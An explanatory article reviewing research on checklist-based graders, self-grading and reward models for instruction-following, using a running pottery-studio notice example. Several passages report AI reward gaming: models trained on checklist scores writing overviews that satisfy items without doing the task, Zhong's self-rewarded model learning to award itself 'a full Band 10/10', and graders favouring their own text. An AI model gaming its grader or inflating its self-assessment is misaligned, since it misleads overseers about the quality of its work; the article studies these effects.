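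The measure also penalises the choosing step for formatting errors. When a model didn't reply with a valid number, the researchers gave it the score of its worst answer. This often happened in under 5% of cases, but most reported differences are small. If 5% of choices were invalid and the worst answer scored 30 points below the average, the penalty would lower the score by 1.5 points. A real system could return the first draft instead.

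The statistical test has a similar limitation. The researchers started from the hypothesis that choosing is no better than writing, and in most cases they found too little evidence to reject it. That isn't evidence that the two are equal, especially on MT-Bench, where each model had only 160 responses to judge.

The difficulty of choosing also depends on the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with answers to unrelated questions, and wrong mathematics answers with numbers 100 times too large or too small. Models then chose much better on trivia and also improved on mathematics. Some violations of written instructions are similarly obvious, such as a hashtag in a post that should have none, while others are easy to miss, such as a notice five words over its limit. Asking only which answer is best doesn't direct the model to look for either. The researchers deliberately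 left out more elaborate methods, such as breaking the problem into parts.

### What a checklist could add

Methods based on agreement fail when most drafts make the same mistake. When Ferraz and colleagues asked four models for a Twitter post without hashtags, all four added them. Suppose a model adds hashtags to 70% of its drafts. A pool of eight will contain at least one draft without hashtags 94% of the time, but on average 5.6 of the eight will have them, so the most typical draft probably will too. A grader that checks for hashtags can reject those drafts even when they are the majority.

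A checklist also gives each draft a verdict that doesn't depend on the other drafts. Selecting by consistency or confidence still picks a winner when all eight drafts are bad, and gives no sign that the system should draw more. With a checklist, if every draft fails the hashtag question, the system can draw again or rewrite, using the critique to identify what to fix.

The two approaches could be combined by using a checklist to keep the drafts with the fewest violations, then minimum Bayes risk to choose among them. If three of eight drafts tied for the fewest, minimum Bayes risk would need 6 comparisons instead of 56. Wu and colleagues expect a separate rubric for each question would improve their results, but they didn't test this.

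The combination would still depend on the grader detecting violations. If it missed four out of five violations, as the untrained Mistral grader did in DeCRIM's tests, most of the posts with hashtags would reach the second stage, where their number would again make them more likely to be chosen.

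## Training on checklist grades and on a model's own grades

Wu and colleagues trained models on drafts picked by minimum Bayes risk, so that the finished model needed to answer only once. Checklist grades can also supply training data. The system samples, grades and ranks answers as before, but uses the ranking to train the model instead of returning the winner to a user. If this worked perfectly, the model's first draft of the pottery studio's notice would follow every instruction, and the studio wouldn't need a grader.

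### How grading errors affect training

Selection depends on a handful of verdicts for each prompt, while training pools many thousands. Suppose the system draws two answers to each prompt, grades each one as pass or fail, and keeps the pair only if one passes and the other fails. The passing answer becomes the preferred one. A pair teaches the right lesson if the preferred answer complies and the other doesn't, and the wrong lesson if the grader has them the wrong way round. If the grader's errors are independent:

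right pairs / wrong pairs = t/(1 − t) × (1 − f)/f

Here t is the share of compliant answers that the grader passes, and f is its false-pass rate. A grader that passes 90% of compliant answers and 30% of non-compliant ones produces 21 right pairs for every wrong one (9 × 2.33). That ratio is a strong signal for training, even though selection with the same grader could never exceed 81.8% compliance in the earlier example. The untrained Mistral grader in DeCRIM's tests passed roughly 70% of compliant answers and 64% of non-compliant ones, which gives a ratio of only 1.3.

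Consistent errors don't cancel out like this. If a grader always overlooks a missing refund date, its grades won't train the model to include one, and if it favours long answers, its grades will push the model towards longer answers in pair after pair.

### Two ways of writing a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which trains a model to make answers that score well against a checklist more likely. The researchers used it to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that already followed instructions fairly well. A model about ten times larger, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the checklists and graded the answers, so the study tested checklists, not self-grading.

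The simpler way to write a checklist is to show the larger model the prompt and ask it to list the requirements, much as DeCRIM's decomposer does. In the alternative method, four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the prompt, with varying success, and the larger model then lists the ways such answers can fail.

For the studio's notice, a direct checklist might include the item "Does the notice say when refunds will arrive?" If the larger model has seen a candidate that promises a refund "soon", it might instead write "Does the notice give a calendar date for refunds?", which is easier to grade. Viswanathan and colleagues wanted items to be objective and cover one requirement each, partly because rewarding a bad answer often harms training more than failing to reward a good one.

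The researchers compared the two methods on prompts from InFoBench, a test of instructions with several requirements. On 50 prompts, they preferred the candidate-based checklist 56% of the time and the direct one 38% of the time. When GPT-4o compared the checklists for all 500 prompts, it chose the candidate-based one 51% of the time and the direct one 41% of the time. The researchers rated the candidate-based lists as more complete, by 82.0 to 74.0, but GPT-4o rated the direct lists as more complete, by 69.2 to 64.8.

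The larger model also gives each candidate-based item an importance weight from 0 to 100. In early experiments, training on checklist scores sometimes led models to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. An overview can apparently satisfy many items without doing what the user asked. To prevent this, the researchers added the same requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The answer must address the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant material, and its tone must suit the context.

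### From a checklist to a preference pair

Using the candidate-based method, Viswanathan and colleagues built checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. For each prompt, the 7B model wrote two answers. The system then turned them into training data in four steps:

1. The 72B model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the system averages the scores.
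2. If a program can check an item exactly, such as the presence of a keyword, the model writes one. A pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the system averages this with the judge's score.
3. The system calculates each answer's total, weighting the items by importance.
4. It keeps the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one item. The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the preferred one.

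The instructions for writing programs tell the model to write code only when it is sure the check will be exact, and to decline about 95% of the time.

The 7B model then learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, the method Wu and colleagues used. Suppose the studio's training pair consists of notice A, which is too long, and notice C, which leaves out the refund date. With some invented weights and scores, the calculation might look like this:

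| Checklist item | Weight | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 words | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Refund date | 100 | 95 | 10 |
| No exclamation marks | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Friendly tone | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Universal requirement | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 84.0 | 68.6 |

A's 40 for length is the average of the program's 0 and a mistaken 80 from the judge. Averaging seems a strange choice here, because it lets the judge's guess change a score that the program can determine exactly by counting words.

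A becomes the preferred answer, although it breaks the word limit. This ranking is sensible, but training on it makes an overlong notice more likely relative to a short one without a date. The model can learn to include the date and stay within the word limit only if the shorter notice is preferred in other pairs.

### Results on five tests

The table compares the checklist method with other ways of training the same 7B model. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models. IFEval and FollowBench scores are the percentage of prompts whose answer satisfies every constraint, while InFoBench scores are the percentage of individual requirements met. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are win rates against a GPT-4 model, but only the Arena-Hard rates are adjusted for style.

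| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Imitating the 72B model's answers | 64.1 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 29.2 | 33.3 |
| Skywork scores | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM scores | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B model's scores, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
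| 72B model's scores, with checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist method improved the score on every test, though the gain on IFEval was at most one prompt out of 541. With more lenient scoring, which overlooks some surface formatting, the IFEval gain was 2.3 points. The researchers saw moderate variation between their trained models on this test, so even this larger gain could partly be noise.

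The paper's title is more accurate for written constraints than for general requests. Skywork beat the checklist method on both general tests, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, but it made the model worse at satisfying every constraint on IFEval and FollowBench.

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same 72B judge, almost the same grading prompt and 25 scores per judgement. Training on the judge's scores without a checklist made the model worse on all three constraint tests, while training with one improved it by 6.0 points on InFoBench and 3.9 on FollowBench. An example from the paper suggests why. The judge graded two Spanish translations, one good and the other a garbled mixture of languages, and gave both 100 when it had no checklist. When it scored specific items, it gave the good one 95.2 and the garbled one zero.

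FollowBench adds constraints level by level, so it also shows where training helped. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 88.6% at the first level and from 54.4% to 61.8% at the fifth. The gain did not grow steadily from level to level, but the model seems to have learned to keep track of several requirements at once.

The benefit of the checking programs was less clear. Removing them lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3% to 73.8%, but raised compliance with format constraints, the kind that programs should check best, from 64.0% to 68.7%. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, also scored higher on FollowBench when trained without the programs (55.3%) than with them (51.7%). Although this way of using programs in training did little, a program can enforce a word limit very well when selecting an answer.

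Candidate-based checklists produced better models on two of the three constraint tests:

| Checklist used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 69.5 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| Candidate-based | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a direct checklist mostly repeats the prompt, which the model has already partly learned to follow, while failed candidates provide new information.

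### Training well and choosing well

A grader that produces good training data is not necessarily the best one for choosing an answer. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader picks the better of two answers, Skywork beat the checklist method by 89.9% to 80.7% on difficult chat questions and was also well ahead on reasoning and safety. But training on Skywork's scores gave worse results on constraints than training on checklist scores.

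The answers compared in RewardBench differ in many ways besides whether they follow instructions, which may explain part of this. Training also depends on whether the scores together push the model in a useful direction. RLCF's success doesn't show that a checklist would choose well among a model's drafts for a user, and the researchers didn't compare their trained model with the original model using a checklist to pick among its answers.

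With training, the grading is done once in advance instead of at every request. It took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, while the training itself took about three. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about the same, but gains on FollowBench became less consistent. This much one-off computation is probably worthwhile for a company answering millions of requests, but a studio that sends a few notices a month would do better to sample three drafts and pick one.

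### Whether checklists make graders more accurate

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested the graders themselves in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways. The first used a basic prompt, and the second asked for items that anticipated the content of a good answer. The third and fourth made the basic list half as long and one and a half times as long. In the fifth, GPT-4o criticised and revised its own list, and the sixth used the prompt from TICK, an earlier checklist method.

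Eight models then graded answers with and without these checklists. On one task they chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs, and on the other they scored 250 answers from 1 to 5. With a checklist, a grader first answered each item and then gave an overall verdict. RLCF instead calculates the overall score from the item grades, so the grader cannot override them.

The researchers suspected that some cases don't need a checklist. They had each grader judge a case ten times without one, and added the checklist only when the number of dissenting votes reached a threshold. For example, a 7–3 split between two answers counts as three dissenting votes.

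Checklists helped mainly when the grader compared two answers. On this task, six of the eight graders did worst without a checklist, and using checklists selectively brought a statistically clear improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of grader and checklist. When graders scored answers from 1 to 5, selective use brought no clear improvement in any combination.

No single way of writing the checklist was best for every grader and task. Items that anticipated the answer's content worked well for GPT-4o, both when comparing answers and when scoring them. Llama-3.1-8B also did best with these items when scoring answers, but did best with TICK's prompt when comparing them. So a user who changes the grader may also need to change how they write checklists.

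The scoring task may have been too noisy to reveal a benefit. Human experts' ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones, so even an excellent grader would not have matched them closely. Many checklist items that did not help predict the ratings resembled items that people had written for the same prompts. Furuhashi and colleagues think the human raters may have applied their criteria inconsistently. An overall rating is also a poor measure of whether an answer meets a word limit, since a person may give full marks to a charming notice that runs five words over.

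Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, brought published methods together in one software library and sorted them into five types:

| Type | Where the items come from |
|---|---|
| Direct | The prompt, sometimes with a reference answer |
| Contrastive | Differences between good and bad answers |
| Inductive | Feedback or reviews covering many texts |
| Deductive | Broad qualities that an expert has defined |
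| Interactive | What people and models say as they think aloud while evaluating |

RLCF's candidate-based lists are an example of the contrastive method. The direct and contrastive methods write a new list for each prompt, while the other three use one list for a whole collection of texts. A shared list might cover fluency or consistency, but it would not include the studio's 60-word limit unless every prompt had that limit.

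Zhou and Tan also compared direct and contrastive methods of writing checklists on 100 pairs of answers from RewardBench. GPT-5-mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 graded the answers. With direct checklists, the preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10. With contrastive checklists, it scored higher in 70 and lower in 16. The rest tied. This reverses RLCF's ranking of the two methods, but the difference is small for 100 pairs, and picking an answer is a different task from training a model.

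### Learning from several failed answers

RLCF uses a checklist only to rank answers, so it discards any explanation the grader could give for a failure. GOLF, a training method introduced by Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, keeps this information. It was designed for a common problem with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and training rewards those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

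GOLF puts the failed answers and a critique of each into one new prompt and asks the model to write better answers. If all the original answers failed and a new one passes, the new answer replaces one of the failures. In a group of eight, the average score is then 1/8. The successful answer scores 7/8 above the average and the other seven score 1/8 below it, and these differences provide a training signal. Training treats the new answer as a response to the original prompt, without the critiques, so the model learns to produce it on the first attempt.

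The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on prompts with constraints that a program can check. IFBench is a test like IFEval but much harder for these models.

| Training | IFEval: 4B | IFEval: 8B | IFBench: 4B | IFBench: 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 81.5 | 83.6 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| Pass-or-fail rewards | 84.5 | 84.8 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Rewards and critique-guided rewrites | 85.2 | 85.6 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
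| GOLF | 86.5 | 87.8 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

Ordinary pass-or-fail rewards account for most of the improvement on IFBench. GOLF scores 1.3 to 2.2 points higher than the method that uses critiques without combining attempts. Removing the other failed attempts from GOLF's prompt lowered instruction-following performance by 2.0%, and removing the critiques lowered it by 3.6%.

For these constraints, the researchers made the critiques by converting the results of checking programs into plain language. On open-ended tasks, a separate 235-billion-parameter model graded and criticised the answers. The results therefore show that a model can learn from good critiques of several drafts, but not that it can write those critiques itself.

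Another of the paper's experiments separates the two abilities. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions in biology, chemistry and law, then revised its answers. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item on a checklist. After training with GOLF, the model's revisions passed 28.4% of the time when it had to find its own faults and 57.1% when it could see the checklist. The untrained model's rates were 13.8% and 31.8%, so seeing the checklist raised the pass rate more than training did.

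### Models that supply their own grades

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate grader. They wanted the grading to improve along with the model being trained, and a fixed reward model can't improve.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 conversations written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and graded them from 0 to 5, adding a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It graded every answer three times, and the three scores were averaged. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair, unless they tied. After direct preference optimisation on these pairs, the new model wrote and graded the next set of answers.

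| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval | Agreement with human rankings when grading | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round of self-grading | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Before training on the grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings of two answers 65.1% of the time. Training on them raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-grading added only 3.0 more. The model got better at grading its own answers mainly because of human judgements, which the researchers had used to filter the grading examples.

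The wording of the scale also mattered. Before the model was trained on the grading examples, its grades agreed with human rankings only 26.6% of the time under a different five-point prompt, which described levels of quality instead of adding points.

Answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. Judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so the AlpacaEval gains may partly reflect that preference. Human comparisons also favoured the later models, but the researchers did the judging themselves, on only 50 prompts. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model was learning to exploit its own grading.

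Their scale does reward an answer "without extraneous information", but it has no item for a length limit in the prompt.

### What happens without criteria

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) describes a small experiment that removed the criteria. After each answer, Zhong asked Qwen3.5-2B what reward from 0 to 9 it would give itself, and used that number as the training reward. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, and some were moral dilemmas. Zhong repeated the training 60 times, with the same prompts in the same order but different random seeds.

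By the end of the runs, the models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, while others said they loved the universe, became loyal to a political party or wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to call its own answer "a full Band 10/10".

The training rewarded a rating reply for containing any valid number, so it didn't directly reward the model for giving high ratings. But it made an answer rated 9 more likely than one rated 7, whatever the reason for the 9. If an answer includes a perfect score for itself, the model is probably more likely to repeat that score when grading it.

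Before training, when Zhong asked the model to grade its own answers, it gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9. Because the scores varied so little, a chance preference for one kind of answer could determine which answer was picked. Each round of training then changed the model that graded the next round, so an early chance preference could grow stronger.

Zhong calls this a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, and questions about its own feelings have no agreed answer that could be used to correct the grades. Prompts with a word limit would at least give a grader something definite to check. Still, the experiment shows that a model's grades need some outside check if training relies on them.

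### Safeguards in larger systems

The model supplied its own rewards, but Yuan and colleagues kept other parts of the process independent of it. Besides the human examples, they used a fixed model to write most of the new prompts, and they used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive versions of the model and help decide when to stop each round of training.

Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses self-grading more selectively. According to the cloud company DigitalOcean, rule-based functions give a reward of 1 or 0 in areas including mathematics, coding and complex instruction following. The model judges its own answers only on subjective tasks such as creative writing. Here, a program would check the studio's word limit and the model would judge the friendly tone.

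Moonshot also trained the critic before relying on it. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the developers' technical report, describes how they first fine-tuned the model on examples of preferred answers. The model then compares its answers in pairs against written criteria, some of which people have annotated. The general criteria include clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity. Other rules forbid answers that open with praise or justify themselves, which should penalise the trick that Zhong's model learned.

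Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers, which can correct its judgement. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) calls this "closed-loop refinement". It is less certain whether the correction carries over to tone or style, and K2's overall benchmark scores can't isolate the effect because they reflect all of its training.

Another safeguard is to take the grades from other models. *Co-RL* (Li, 2026) trained several models at once, each rewarded by its peers. Using models of different families and sizes and rewording the training prompts reduced their shared errors and made training less likely to collapse. Without any correct answers to learn from, the models achieved average gains of 3.0% to 8.6% on seven text benchmarks. Those gains are in reasoning, however, and peers can correct a blind spot only if at least some of them don't share it.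 Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that this is far from certain.

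## IF-RewardBench: how often graders notice a broken instruction

Selection, revision and self-training all work badly when the grader passes answers that break an instruction. DeCRIM measured how often that happens, but in a small test with graders from 2023 and 2024. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu et al., 2026) tested 22 graders, most of them newer, on more complex and varied instructions.

### What the benchmark contains

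IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. In 393 of them, the user sends a single message. Another 202 come at the end of a longer conversation whose earlier requirements still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types a message. The researchers chose these from about 24,600 instructions and favoured complex ones, so graders would probably do better on everyday requests.

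Sixteen models wrote the responses in IF-RewardBench, with one model writing all eight for each instruction. A model grading its own drafts chooses from a similar set of responses, which have much the same style and differ mainly in the constraints they break. But the grader was usually a different model from the writer, so the benchmark tests grading in general rather than self-grading.

People judged whether each response met each constraint, except where an existing test came with a checking program. Two annotators worked independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. The final set has 6,011 responses, which satisfy 74.6% of their constraints.

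The benchmark also ranks the responses. One response beats another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. Among the pottery studio's notices, B beats both A and C because it satisfies all four constraints. A is too long and C lacks the refund date, so neither beats the other. Annotators removed pairs that were hard to judge, such as two responses that both break a constraint but to different degrees. The remaining 9,145 pairs are therefore clearer than many of the choices a real system has to make.

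Wen and colleagues report two main measures. The first is F1 on violated constraints, which DeCRIM also uses. If a set of responses breaks 12 constraints and a grader reports 10 violations, 6 of them real, it caught half the violations and 60% of its reports are right, so its F1 is 0.55.

Kendall's correlation measures how well a grader ranks responses. It is the number of pairs the grader puts in the right order, minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. If a grader gets eight pairs right and reverses two, its score is 0.6. A score of zero means the grader reverses as many pairs as it gets right, and a negative score means it reverses more. The version in the paper also adjusts for ties.

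### How much the graders missed

| Grader | F1 on violations | Violations caught (estimate) | Ranking with a checklist | Ranking by overall comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 68% | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 60% | 0.609 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 59% | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.628 | 54% | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 54% | 0.525 | Not tested |
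| GLM-4.6 | 0.531 | 43% | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.496 | 37% | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.336 | 24% | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.282 | 19% | 0.230 | 0.097 |

The third column gives estimates calculated from the paper's F1 scores and the share of constraints satisfied; the paper doesn't report these figures itself. They are rough because the paper averages F1 over instructions instead of pooling all the verdicts. By the same calculation, every grader in the table wrongly rejects between 4% and 8% of satisfied constraints. So the strong graders detect two or three times as many violations as the small Qwen models without wrongly rejecting many more satisfied constraints.

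Even Gemini 3 Pro seems to miss about two in five violations. Suppose 60% of drafts satisfy all five of a prompt's constraints, the rest break one each, and the system picks at random among the drafts that pass every check. If the grader's errors are independent, Gemini 3 Pro's estimated error rates imply that the chosen draft would satisfy all five constraints at most about 78% of the time, however many drafts the system generates. With Qwen-3-8B as the grader, the limit would be about 64%, so the extra drafts would hardly be worth generating.

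The human scores measure how closely a separate group of annotators matched the benchmark's final labels. These annotators missed about a third of the violations, so some of the constraints are hard for anyone to judge.

### Checklists, reasoning and repeated votes

For the overall comparisons, a grader saw the prompt and two responses, but no checklist, and picked the response that followed the instructions better. It compared every pair this way, and the researchers turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. GLM-4.6's correlation was 0.422 with a checklist and 0.270 without one. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation fell less, perhaps because the model is better at finding the constraints in a long prompt. People had corrected these checklists, however, so checklists that a system writes for itself would help it less.

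Dedicated reward models, which worked without a checklist, did much worse, and none had a correlation above 0.133. This fits the RLCF results, in which training on reward models' scores lowered full compliance.

Graders did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6's correlation with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284, and Qwen-3-32B's fell from 0.285 to 0.253. Turning off reasoning to save money could therefore remove much of the benefit of having a grader.

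IF-RewardBench also tested majority voting, with each model grading the same responses several times. With a checklist, GLM-4.6 improved to 0.460 with three votes and 0.484 with five, but using more than five didn't help. Qwen-3-32B gained about 0.01 from three votes and nothing from additional votes, presumably because most of its errors were the same each time.

### Constraints that are hard to judge

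Graders did best on numerical and format constraints, such as a 15-line poem or a response in JSON. They did worst on style and situation constraints, where they also fell furthest behind people. These might ask for magical realism, or ask the model to write as Churchill near the end of the Second World War or as an elderly person with Alzheimer's disease and fragmented memories. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may be too crude for such constraints. The studio's request for a friendly tone is one of them, and a scale from 1 to 5 might suit it better.

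Graders also had more trouble judging a sequence of tasks with separate requirements, or a conditional instruction, than a plain list of requirements. One conditional instruction asks for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese otherwise. The grader has to work out which condition applies before it can judge the language.

A checking program can't handle all the numerical constraints. It can easily count the words in a notice, but it can't check "10 titles, each no more than 8 words" until the titles have been identified. Checking an instruction to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling requires both a simple format check and a judgement about meaning.

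Responses from stronger models were harder to rank. The researchers think this is because those responses are better and vary less. If a weak model's drafts break between zero and four of five constraints, a grader can miss a violation and still put most pairs in the right order. If a strong model's drafts break one constraint at most, missing that violation makes a bad draft look as good as a compliant one. This is a problem for self-critique because a model's own drafts become harder to rank as its writing improves. The graders in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably catch more violations, but they will also be judging better drafts.

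### Choosing one response from eight

An appendix to the paper reports a test of selection itself. The researchers took 300 new prompts from an online chat service, and for each prompt one of the 16 models wrote eight responses. Fifteen graders each chose the best response, and people judged how many constraints it satisfied. The table lists some of the graders with the average share of constraints that their chosen responses satisfied.

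| Grader | Choosing by checklist | Choosing by overall comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 79.6% |

The paper doesn't report how a randomly chosen response would score, but we can estimate it from the weakest graders. Five graders had correlations below 0.06 when they ranked responses by overall comparison, which is close to guessing. The responses they chose satisfied between 79.6% and 81.5% of constraints, so a random choice would probably score about 80%. On that assumption, the best graders gained 5 to 6 percentage points over a random choice, and Qwen-3-8B gained one or two.

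A gain of 5 points from a baseline of 80% removes a quarter of the violations. That is useful, but it takes eight drafts and a good grader. The paper doesn't report the score of the best response in each pool, so it isn't clear how much a perfect grader would have improved the results.

Eight of the twelve graders tested with both methods chose better responses by overall comparison than by checklist, although checklists had produced better rankings. Ties may explain this. A five-item checklist allows only six scores, so several of the eight responses will often share the top one, and IF-RewardBench then averages their quality. Ratings based on 28 pairwise comparisons tie much less often. The differences are only a point or two on 300 prompts, so chance may also explain some of them.

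Comparing only the drafts that tie on the checklist would probably capture much of both benefits.

### When instructions conflict

A system prompt normally takes priority over a user's request. Suppose the system prompt in the studio's software requires every notice to be under 60 words, and an employee asks for a notice of 150 words. If some drafts follow the system prompt and others follow the employee, a grader has to know which instruction takes priority.

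About a fifth of the benchmark's instructions with system prompts came from IHEval, an existing test in which system and user instructions frequently conflict. On these, only Gemini 3 Flash's and GPT-5-mini's overall comparisons correlated positively with the correct ranking (0.161 and 0.211). GLM-4.6's correlation was −0.568, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was −0.474. Ignoring ties, GLM-4.6 put nearly four in five pairs in the wrong order.

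In one example, the system prompt requires exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a holiday and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 preferred the response that followed the user. Gemini 3 Flash correctly preferred the one that followed the system prompt.

Gemini 3 Flash failed on another example, where the two prompts made opposite demands about bullet points, sections and capital letters. It listed the contradictions accurately, then chose the response that followed the user because it seemed more useful. So a grader can read every instruction correctly and still pick the wrong response if it gives priority to the wrong prompt.

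A checklist can settle which prompt takes priority before grading starts. In both examples, the checklist contains only the system prompt's requirements, so the grader doesn't have to decide. With checklists, strong graders did about as well on instructions with system prompts as on single messages. But if a model writes its own checklist and wrongly includes the user's demands, it will penalise the drafts that obeyed the system prompt. Whoever sets up such a system should therefore state the order of priority in the prompt that produces the checklist.

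### A grader trained to judge whole checklists

Most of the same researchers had already built a specialised grader, described in *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, to judge every item on a checklist in a single pass and explain each verdict.

A second fine-tuned model writes the checklists. People inspected 1,000 of them and found 97.5% entirely correct. GPT-4's checklists needed far more correction in the DeCRIM study, though the requests there were messier.

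The training data for the grader began with 110,000 responses from 15 models. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote five critiques of each response, and the researchers filtered them in four steps:

1. Two other models checked whether each explanation was correct and matched its verdict. This removed 11.3% of the data.
2. For length limits, a model found the relevant passage, a program counted its length, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique to match.
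3. A majority vote settled the verdict on each constraint. The researchers dropped any constraint on which fewer than 75% of the critiques agreed.
4. Among the explanations that supported the winning verdict, they kept the one most similar to the others, a form of minimum Bayes risk selection.

People checked 353 of the resulting verdicts and found 96% of them correct.

After the model learned to imitate these critiques, the researchers trained it on its own mistakes. The model wrote ten critiques of a response, and the researchers took one that contained a wrong verdict. They replaced only that verdict and its explanation with correct ones, then used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce the corrected version. Because the two versions were otherwise identical, the training focused on correcting that verdict. Ordinary preference training on whole critiques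 gave worse results on all four of the paper's tests.

| Grader | F1 on violations, average of four tests |
|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 0.794 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one constraint per call | 0.785 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, whole checklist | 0.774 |
| o4-mini, whole checklist | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, whole checklist | 0.395 |

IF-CRITIC's overall lead over Gemini 3 Pro is small. It did better on two of the four tests and worse on the other two, and its biggest lead was on a test that used instructions from the researchers' own collection. But its score is twice that of Qwen2.5-72B, a general model from the same family with five times as many parameters. A small model therefore seems able to learn to detect violations if it is given good examples.

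Counting was the weakest point in the raw critiques. Of the four filters, the one that used a program to count made the most difference. Removing it lowered the score on every test by 0.03 to 0.07. The score combines F1 on satisfied and violated constraints.

The same experiments help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether to grade constraints separately. Reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generally did better with the whole checklist in one call, while models without a reasoning mode did better with one constraint per call. GPT-4-Turbo, which did much better with separate calls in DeCRIM's test, has no reasoning mode.

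The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from several graders. CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, and SysBench tests whether a model follows its system prompt. Scores on both are the percentage of prompts whose answer satisfies every constraint. Multi-IF uses constraints that a program can check, and the table gives the score for the first turn of each conversation.

| Source of rewards | Multi-IF | CFBench | SysBench | Time per training step, relative to IF-CRITIC |
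|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.1 | 46 | 35.7 | – |
| Skywork reward model | 75.3 | 50 | 44.5 | 1.04 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.6 | 54 | 59.3 | 3.08 |
| IF-CRITIC | 81.9 | 59 | 66.8 | 1.00 |

When used as the grader in training, IF-CRITIC produced the best model on all three tests in about a third of the time that QwQ-32B, a larger general model, needed. Random grading errors do less harm in training than in selection, but a faster and more accurate grader should also help a system that chooses among drafts.

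### Graders that favour their own text

IF-CRITIC judges other models' answers. In self-critique, a model grades its own answers, which raises the problem of self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own output too highly.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model favour their own writing. Each model summarised news articles, then compared its summaries with those written by the other models and by people. A model may prefer its own summaries because they are better, which isn't bias. But if GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and both models judge impartially, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own only 30% of the time. In the experiment, the two rates added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

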